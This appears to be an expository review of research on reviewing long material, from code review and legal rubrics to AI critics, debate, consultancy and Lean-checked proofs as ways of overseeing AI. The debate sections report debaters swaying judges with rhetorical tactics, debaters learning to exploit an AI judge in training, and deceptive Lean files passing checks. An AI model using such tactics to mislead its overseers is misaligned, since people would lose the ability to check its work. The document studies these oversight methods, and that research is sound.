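Developers often ask for separate pull requests when a change does two unrelated things. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review a change to a small arcade game. The change added behavior for one enemy and reorganized a method that all the enemies share. It had about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half the participants received it as one pull request and half as two, one for each purpose. They had all practiced on the game's code first and had no time limit.

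| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting did not raise the number of defects found. The gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the experiment had so few participants that it could also have missed a real effect. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a fall in recall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

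Review time was also about the same. People with two pull requests found their first defect slightly sooner, after 5.0 minutes instead of 5.8, but took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.4 to find a second. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that switching to the other pull request slowed the reviewers down. Neither difference is statistically reliable.

The clearest result is the drop in false alarms, for which the researchers report a p-value of 0.03. The published figures imply that nobody raised more than one, so six of 14 people raised a false alarm in one group and one of 14 did in the other. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, which makes the result suggestive at best. A plausible explanation for the drop is that people with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, as screen recordings showed, and could find information there that ruled out a false alarm.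 For example, one false alarm was a complaint that only one class used a certain method, when others did too.

This experiment tested whether separating two purposes helps, not whether shortening long material does. A hundred lines is easy to read in one sitting, so splitting a change of two thousand lines might improve recall more. It could also do harm if a defect depended on both halves.

### Checklists and guided review

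Reviewers with a checklist still read all the material, but look for one kind of problem at a time. In an experiment published in 2022, 70 Java developers at an outsourcing company reviewed the three code changes that Baum and colleagues had used. One group had no aid, and another had an 18-item checklist with at least one item relevant to each defect. A third had a guided version that presented the same items one class or method at a time and highlighted the code to check.

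The developers found very few defects, with or without help. On average they caught 12.5% of them in the small change, 7.5% in large change A and 2.4% in large change B, compared with 59%, 35% and 35% in the original experiment. Most of them did not regularly review code, and they answered fewer than half the questions about what the two large changes did.

Recall was so low that the experiment could hardly show whether the aids worked. The plain checklist seemed to help in large change B, where developers who used it found more defects per minute. The guided version seemed to help in the small change, but that effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for stress, hours already worked and other differences. In large change A, the guided version was associated with slightly lower recall. The researchers made many comparisons, so a few would look meaningful by chance. The guided version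 added about half an hour to the session, and the researchers suspect that its fixed sequence became a burden in longer reviews.

A larger experiment separated the effect of a checklist's content from the effect of being told to look for security problems. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code with two security flaws. The code wrote a user's email address and password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Of those three, one had no checklist, one had a general checklist of 22 items, and one had a checklist of seven items that all applied to this code.

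| Group | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, and the checklists added no measurable improvement. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have failed to detect a 10-point increase in the share of flaws found from adding a checklist.

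Reviewers' lack of knowledge may explain why the checklists did not help more. An item about encryption strength directs the reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is weak or look it up. One participant who missed this flaw said, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A checklist can thus help reviewers search, but it raises the maximum share of flaws they can find only if it also supplies the facts they lack. Some participants also read the checklist only after finishing the review.

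The instruction to look for security problems may also have made reviewers miss more faults of other kinds, but the experiment could not measure this because the code had no other planted defects. A team that wants to catch both kinds might ask one person to look for security problems and another to check whether the program does what it should.

### Scoring legal work by criteria

A rubric is a checklist that assigns points to separate criteria of quality. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall preference on 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a deposition or revising a clause to favor a client. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following instructions on how thorough, precise and clear to be. Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts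 or chose the better answer in each pair.

| | Overall preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that favored the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first row. Preferences look more accurate in the second row than any one lawyer's judgment because pooling removes much of the random error. With about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels on a task, the majority would be right about 93% of the time if each judgment were independently right 66.9% of the time.

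Rubrics did worse partly because answers of different quality often earned the same points. About three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion were ties. The lawyers may have noticed merits that the rubrics left out, or these rubrics may have been poorly suited to the planned differences in quality. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agreement between the lawyers was modest. A lawyer's preference matched the majority choice of the others for the same task and quality levels 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the versions.

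The preferences also depended heavily on length. In the original comparisons, the answer meant to be better was longer 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of this drop, or 13.3 points. That is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a margin of error from about 44% to 94%. Without the effect of length, lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two figures cover different pairs, and length may affect rubric scores too. The 66% may also not all be bias, because a longer answer may deserve to win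 for covering more.

The experiment is a reason not to assume that more detailed scoring makes oversight more accurate. It doesn't show that asking reviewers for an overall preference is a good way to find errors. For example, a lawyer can correctly prefer the better of two memoranda without noticing that it cites a nonexistent case.

### Ordering by dependency instead of the alphabet

Reordering keeps the material whole and brings related parts closer together. Most review tools list files alphabetically, which can put a function far from the code that calls it. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey in which 42% of developers followed the displayed order. Only 10% considered alphabetical order optimal, while 54% considered it suboptimal and 36% were neutral. Many wanted to start with the main logic or see related files together. Some described writing comments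 that a later file made irrelevant.

About two-thirds of the developers wanted to be able to customize the order of files, and 41% already rearranged files in their heads or with other tools. Those who defended alphabetical order mostly valued its predictability or thought that order hardly matters in small changes.

The survey by Rahman and colleagues does not show that a different file order would help developers find more defects. Although 64% were concerned or uncertain about whether file order had affected their ability to find bugs, only about 8% answered "yes", and the rest of that group answered "maybe". Developers are also poor judges of the effect of file order, since most participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues did not notice it.

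That experiment does suggest that putting the defect more affected by position first could help. Participants found an average of 0.88 of the two defects when the file with that defect, the corner case, came last, and 1.04, or 18% more, when it came first. The gain could be partly chance, and because some file must come last, a team would have to know in advance which one most needs to be reviewed early.

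The evidence for ordering by dependency is weaker. Baum and colleagues tested it directly, and their results leaned in its favor for whole files but were inconclusive. Nobody has yet shown that it reliably raises recall. A tool that offers this ordering adds little work for reviewers, though, and may make reviewing more pleasant.

### A contract with sound clauses that conflict

The hundred-page contract with two notice periods shows how much depends on where a team makes the cuts. Suppose the team has ten hours of reviewing time and its reviewers know enough to recognize the conflict. The reading formula, again with k at 0.5, gives the chance that one person takes in both page 4 and page 71:

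| Division of the work | Chance of finding the conflict |
|---|---|
| Ten readers, ten consecutive pages each | 0% |
| Five blocks of 20 pages, with one reader for each of the ten pairs of blocks | 28% |
| One reader for the whole contract, with rests | 90% |
| Ten readers, one subject each, with eight pages on ending the contract | 95% |

Reviewers who divide a contract by page number can miss contradictions between pages, however good they are. If page 4 sets a notice period of thirty days and page 71 sets a different one, a reviewer who sees only one of those pages can't detect the conflict. But if each reviewer also had a signed list of agreed terms that set the period at sixty days, the reviewer of page 4 could see that thirty was wrong without reading page 71. Reviewers who judge a summary clause by clause can similarly check each clause against the source text. If the source is consistent,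 two contradictory clauses can't both be faithful to it, so reviewers can find the error without comparing the clauses to each other.

Assigning every pair of blocks to a reader guarantees that someone has both pages. But each reader then has 40 pages to cover in an hour, and the team together reads the contract four times. One rested reader does much better with the same ten hours, but the chance would fall from 90% to about 20% if that reader worked without a break and k halved every hour.

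Dividing by subject works best here, provided that whoever sorts the clauses puts both notice periods under the same heading. Sorting takes extra time and some legal knowledge. Dividing by subject fails when conflicting clauses fall under different subjects. Suppose a clause on page 4 also frees a customer who leaves from any further payment, while one on page 52, under fees, requires a full year's payment regardless. The reader checking how the contract ends and the reader checking fees will each see only one of these clauses, so neither will notice the conflict.

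The team could catch both conflicts by giving each reviewer an event to trace through the contract, instead of a set of pages or a subject. One reviewer supposes that the customer gives notice on 1 March, then uses the whole contract to work out when it ends and what the customer owes. The end date could be 31 March or 30 April, depending on the page, and the customer could owe nothing or a year's fees. Other reviewers might trace a late delivery or a change of owner. Each reviewer needs access to the whole contract but has to read closely only the clauses that apply to the event. The team will still miss a conflict that arises only in an event nobody thought to try.

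## Trials of AI critics, advisers and debate

The remedies so far leave all the searching to people, but a team can also have an AI system search the material and tell the reviewer where to look. An AI critic lists suspected errors in a piece of work. An AI adviser argues for one answer, and in a debate two advisers argue for opposite answers. All three methods depend on faults being easier to confirm than to find, as with the two notice periods in the contract.

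### Critics

OpenAI tested language models as critics of summaries in 2022 and of AI-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that the critiques helped people find flaws in both kinds of work, but that the critics also reported problems that did not exist. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize, so a stronger critic may do little more than keep up with a stronger author.

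The effect of false alarms depends on who reads the critique. Suppose a critic lists 30 suspected errors in a report and 8 of them are real. A reviewer who can check each item identifies the 8 real errors and discards the other 22. A reviewer who accepts the whole list also catches all 8 but sends the author 22 false complaints. A reviewer who gives up after ten items may find only two or three of the real errors.

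### A hundred errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured the recall of AI critics by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Some errors were altered statements, and others were deletions of information a reader needs, such as how the researchers calculated their main measure. The first version of the test was too easy for the models, and the deletions helped make it harder. Eleven systems, including the commercial tools Refine.ink and Reviewer3, then reviewed the papers. The table shows some of the results.

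| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | 3,641 |

Running the same model three times found no new errors, while combining different models raised the total found from 71 to 93. The systems still shared far more misses than chance would produce. There were seven errors that all eleven missed, and there would almost certainly have been none if their misses had been independent.

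All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported every measure and every exclusion, along with the details of their pre-registration, a public plan written before a study begins. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. Unlike a false sentence, a deletion may leave nothing wrong in the text, so a critic has to compare the paper with what such a paper should contain to notice the gap.

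Litvak did not count false alarms. The original papers already had flaws, and nobody checked whether the thousands of comments that did not match a planted error were right. If all of those comments were wrong, only about 14% of the best system's comments were useful, but the true share could be much higher. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, and all the systems together made 364, many of them presumably duplicates. Spending one minute on each of the 364 would take six hours per paper, so a reader would need that much time, or a good way to merge the lists, to find the 93 errors.

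An AI model decided which comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions, so small differences between systems mean little. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Litvak cites a separate test with errors planted in papers from eight fields, in which the best system found 71.6%. Newer models may do better on both tests, but the finding about omissions may last longer, because pooling eleven systems did not help reveal them.

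### AI judges and long documents

AI judges, which score work rather than criticize it, also seem to get less reliable as the material gets longer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, compared AI and human ratings of whether an answer was supported by the documents it drew on. The three AI judges they examined closely all matched the human ratings less well on longer answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined most sharply because it often gave full marks to long answers with unsupported claims.

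The longer answers were also harder to rate. People had rated most of the short answers as either fully supported or severely unsupported, but many of the long ones fell in between, and judges find it harder to tell a partly supported answer from a fully supported one. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the decline comes from length. Panels of judges chosen separately for each answer matched human ratings better overall than the best single judge did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 compared with 0.63, but they too were less reliable on long answers than on short ones.

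Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, found a larger failure when three small AI models judged summaries. For news articles, the models' ratings of coverage (how much of the important content a summary includes) correlated with human ratings at 0.64 to 0.85. For government reports, the correlations were between −0.31 and −0.06, and combining the models' ratings raised the correlation only to about zero. An older automatic measure reached 0.58 on the same reports, so the human ratings were not too noisy to match.

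The paper gives the average length of these reports as about 27,600 words, but it also lists one-sentence news summaries at 105 words. The unit is probably characters, which would make the reports about 4,500 words long. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result. Two of the three models matched human ratings of the government summaries' accuracy fairly well, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.66. With scientific papers of about the same length, two of the three did worse on accuracy than on coverage. The correlations for both sets seem to come from ranking only 12 summarizing systems, so each is imprecise.

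To judge coverage, a model has to notice what a summary left out, and the critics of the psychology papers failed to notice omissions. Judging accuracy is easier in one respect, because the judge can start from a sentence in the summary and look for its source.

### A single adviser

In an experiment published in 2022, people who could question an AI model answered more exam and reading questions correctly than either people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that AI advice helps oversight, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

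A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person just answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest without checking them. Suppose the person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they get 82%. But if a later model gets 90% right, including everything the person knows, the pair also gets 90% and the person adds nothing. This explanation fits the exam questions better than the reading questions, where a person and a model may have different skills to combine.

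Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided, about medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had initially answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

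| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, with the two arguments | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The conversations helped people, but people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer the model first gave. They reached the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. Going by the published averages, they also rejected about 18% of the model's right initial answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. If a model held a false view consistently, people would have fewer chances to correct it in these ways.

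Reading arguments for both options made no reliable difference to overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question they stated their confidence, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They ended up 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

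Researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, including participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they confirmed one of them. In their example of a Lojban question, GPT-4's argument had several steps, from translating "at the funeral" to choosing between "cry" and "scream". A participant who confirmed the first step would still not know whether the last was right.

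Another ten people answered the questions using only web searches and were 73% accurate. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, although two others did very badly. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that people should research a question before they see the AI's answer. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time make independent mistakes, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions, and 89% of the answers they agree on will be right. Someone else can check the remaining 38%. This benefit shrinks if the person reads the model's answer first and tends to confirm it.

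Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple methods, so little can be concluded from them about scalable oversight in general. The models are also old. But a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which they cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both mainly where people were already better than the AI. The specialists who audited AI verdicts on research reports were an exception to the average result, perhaps because they knew enough about the subject to weigh the evidence.

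### Debates about a passage the judge can't see

In a typical early debate experiment, the judge chooses between two answers to a question about one of the long stories used to test hurried readers. The judge can't see the story, but the two debaters can, and each argues for a different answer. They may quote from the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text exactly.

Suppose two debaters disagree about why the captain in a five-thousand-word story turned the ship around. One says that it was out of fuel and quotes, "The gauge read empty." The other quotes the next sentence, in which the captain taps the gauge and the needle swings to full. The judge has read only those two sentences but knows that both are real. Neither debater can invent evidence, and if one quotes misleadingly, the other can supply the context. The judge only has to check whether a few quotations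 support the debaters' conclusions. If this works, the judge's effort depends on the length of the argument, not the length of the material.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser has access to the story and argues for a single answer. Experimenters normally assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, researchers found that two-turn debates, with an argument and a rebuttal for each answer, did not help people answer hard questions about stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues held longer exchanges with human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When AI models replaced the human debaters, there was no clear difference between debate and consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI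 models did help weaker judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. An opponent thus seems to make persuasive skill less dangerous, at least when the opponent is equally skilled and can quote the same text.

These experiments leave two doubts about whether debate helps in ordinary review. First, part of the benefit may come from showing the judge evidence that the experimenter had hidden. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Second, an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, whereas real AI systems argue for the answer they rate best. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a modern model that was free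 to choose its answer.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate can correct such opinions about little-known developments in science and technology. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only funded early research on them, when it actually restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two such statements, read a debate or a consultancy session in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued, and chose again.

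Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. These percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if its members had switched to guessing at random. If 92 people guessed at random, their accuracy would be at least 7.6 points above or below 50% about one time in six.

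Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with people or with AI models. The published percentages imply that, across all three groups, accuracy among 324 people rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it. This is better evidence that debate helped, though about two in five people were still wrong afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Combining the judges' separate votes worked better, with weighted votes reaching 65%.

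AI judges gained less consistently than people did. When models were not told what to believe, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The difference from people is partly because most of the larger models were already right 85% to 93% of the time, so a debate had little to correct and could cast doubt on right answers. Other tests used models instructed to hold a false belief, but a model that kept that belief may simply have been following its instructions.

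### Rhetoric and detective stories

A debater may also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: writing at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to the facts it had presented first. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and named the culprit.

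The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tactics worked. The researchers told the debaters to use these tactics and kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than it would be in ordinary debates. But a model that trains against human judges for a long time might find stronger tactics.

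Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used a manipulative tactic. When asked about debates without such tactics, 49% reported noticing one. Knowing about the tactics didn't seem to help, since people who already knew the tactic used in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't.

Even without any tactics, about 37 of 72 judges (51%) named the right suspect. The researchers had made the task difficult by choosing as the rival suspect the innocent person readers of the story most often blamed. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%, the last well below the 50% expected from guessing.

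In one story, a necklace goes missing. Marks in the carpet point to the culprit, but a colonel in a baggy suit had large pockets and an opportunity to take it. Of the judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. Both sides had presented real facts from the story, so verified quotations would not have solved the judges' problem of deciding which facts mattered.

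Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. Testing the effect of order would require running each story in both orders.

The two studies also found different relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, high-confidence judgments after a debate were right about 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would improve the data in the first case but not the second, and would need questions with known answers to tell which case applied.

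### Debate as a training signal

Developers might train a model on verdicts from debates. The judge would often be a weaker AI model, because people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer. Elasky and colleagues tested how accurate such verdicts are on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer, so the critic's advantage had to come from ability rather than from evidence the judge couldn't see.

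Debate clearly improved judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, compared with giving judges only the proposer's defense. Scores in those three rose by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that averages the F-scores for recognizing correct answers and for recognizing wrong ones. The other two pairings showed no reliable change. In the three that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as they did without debate. This reduction is especially valuable in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work.

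Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In code, for example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with it. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Judges instead treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to weigh against the proposer's. Because the evidence comes from only five pairings, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis that needs more tests.

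The rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, which suggests that a developer could skip the full debate. Rebuttals might still matter in training, because without them debaters could learn to write critiques that sound convincing but that a reply would refute.

The study measured the quality of the verdicts but did not use them to train models. Carro and colleagues cite three studies that did train models this way. In one, practice debates between copies of a model improved judges' accuracy. In another, training with a weaker AI judge made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A 2026 study found that debate training led models to game the reward less than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

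Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method in which two AI advisers with different answers to an expert-level question look for the specific point on which they disagree, examine the evidence, and may adopt each other's answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method concerns questions on which one of the two initial answers is right, so standard debate did no better than picking one of them at random.

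When the two advisers agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the result in those cases depends mostly on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The method may be a good way to get answers from honest models, but it provides little protection against dishonest ones.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judges | What the judges could see | Result |
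|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations from a hidden story | 84% with human debaters, 74% with one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate on an unfamiliar topic | From 48% to 59% in three groups combined |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Debate about a hidden detective story | About 51% without rhetorical tactics |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The whole problem and a proposed answer | Better verdicts in three of five pairings |
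| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Debate on an expert-level question | 49% with debate, 62% when advisers could change their minds |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, but differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict. Debate worked best where the judge could confirm a short piece of evidence that settled the question, such as a sentence from a story or an input that breaks a program. A detective story requires the judge to weigh many clues at once, and both sides can cite real ones. On an expert-level question, the judge may be unable to follow the decisive step.

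How much a debate helps also depends on how accurate the judges are without it. People who know nothing about a topic can gain a lot, whereas a model that is already right 90% of the time can easily lose more accuracy than it gains. The comparison with consultancy depends on how often the adviser is right. Debate may beat an adviser who is right half the time but be no better than one who is right 75% or 95% of the time.

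### Where assistance fails

Some true claims have no short proof. If a debater says that a hundred-page contract never limits the supplier's liability, no quotation can prove it. The opponent could refute the claim by quoting a limit, so if the opponent quotes none, that is some evidence that none exists, but only if the judge trusts the opponent to have searched all hundred pages and to want to win. Debate also has trouble when the evidence is spread over many small pieces. If a report concludes from forty experiments that an AI system is safe, one debater can quote ten genuine results that are reassuring and the other can quote ten that are worrying. To decide whether the conclusion follows, the judge has to consider all forty, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

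A judge may also not understand what a quotation means. In the security experiment, many reviewers saw that a program protected passwords with MD5 but did not know that MD5 is weak. If two debaters both quoted that line, the judge would still have to choose between "MD5 is safe for this purpose" and "MD5 is easy to break". If both debaters could quote a security standard, the judge could settle the question by reading it. Without one, the judge would have to rely mostly on how expert each debater sounds, and a debater can sound expert just by using jargon.

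Finally, an adviser can't point out an error that it doesn't recognize. An AI author that checks its own draft will remove the errors it can see, and a critic with the same training will find few of those that remain, so its short list of complaints looks like a sign of good work. In a debate, two copies of one model may argue at length about the conclusion while both accept the same false premise, which gives the judge no reason to question it. The audits of AI verdicts also missed mistakes that specialist and agent shared. A team can estimate the size of this blind spot by giving the critic past work from the same author model, in which later events or outside experts have already exposed errors, and counting how many the critic finds.

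## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Mathematical proofs can be longer and more specialized than any of the material discussed so far, and a single false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Reading it at three minutes a page would take 750 hours, and few people know enough to follow all of it. In 2026, however, computers checked a version of this proof and several others of similar size, and nobody had to read them in full.

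### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean is built around a small trusted program, the kernel, which has to check every proof. The kernel applies fixed rules of logic and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved.

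Suppose a theorem holds only for groups with an even number of elements, and a proof uses it eight million lines later. A human reader could easily forget the condition, which would be a delocalized error. The kernel accepts the later step only if the author has also proved that the group in question has an even number of elements. It checks every step in full, no matter how far apart the two lines are.

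Readers do not have to trust a proof's author, because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, even one that an AI system found by trial and error. Checking a proof this way is easier than finding it. A fully written-out proof is very long, but each step is simple and a computer checks them all, so human effort need not grow with the number of lines.

### Three cases from 2026

On October 26, Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned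 a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route.

Thirty-four errors in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. Specialists had relied on this work for decades, so the list is good evidence that expert readers miss errors. We can't tell what share of the errors specialists caught, because nobody counted the ones they had already found.

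On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, so a person who spent two seconds on each would need about 9,400 hours, or almost five working years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another in 28 minutes. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Human experts check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

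On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

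The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. A single mistake caused all three, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have a 55% chance of being in one without code. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked results.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can establish that a proof proves its formal statement. It can't establish that the statement means what its author intended.

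Lean's website defines a prime as a number larger than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides, then proves that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. If an author left "larger than 1" out of the definition, 1 would count as prime, because no number is both above 1 and below 1. Since 1 divides every number, the proof would take only one line. Lean's kernel would accept it, and in English the theorem would still read "every number larger than 1 has a prime factor", but it would no longer establish anything about primes.

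In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small deceptive files, including one that treats 1 as prime. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated check, including one by a separate checker. Only reading the definitions exposed the problems.

A misstatement that makes a theorem false is less dangerous than one that makes it easier to prove, because an author who tries to prove a false statement will get stuck, which is a warning that something is wrong. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ cannot equal cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a Lean version that accidentally allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and cannot be proved.

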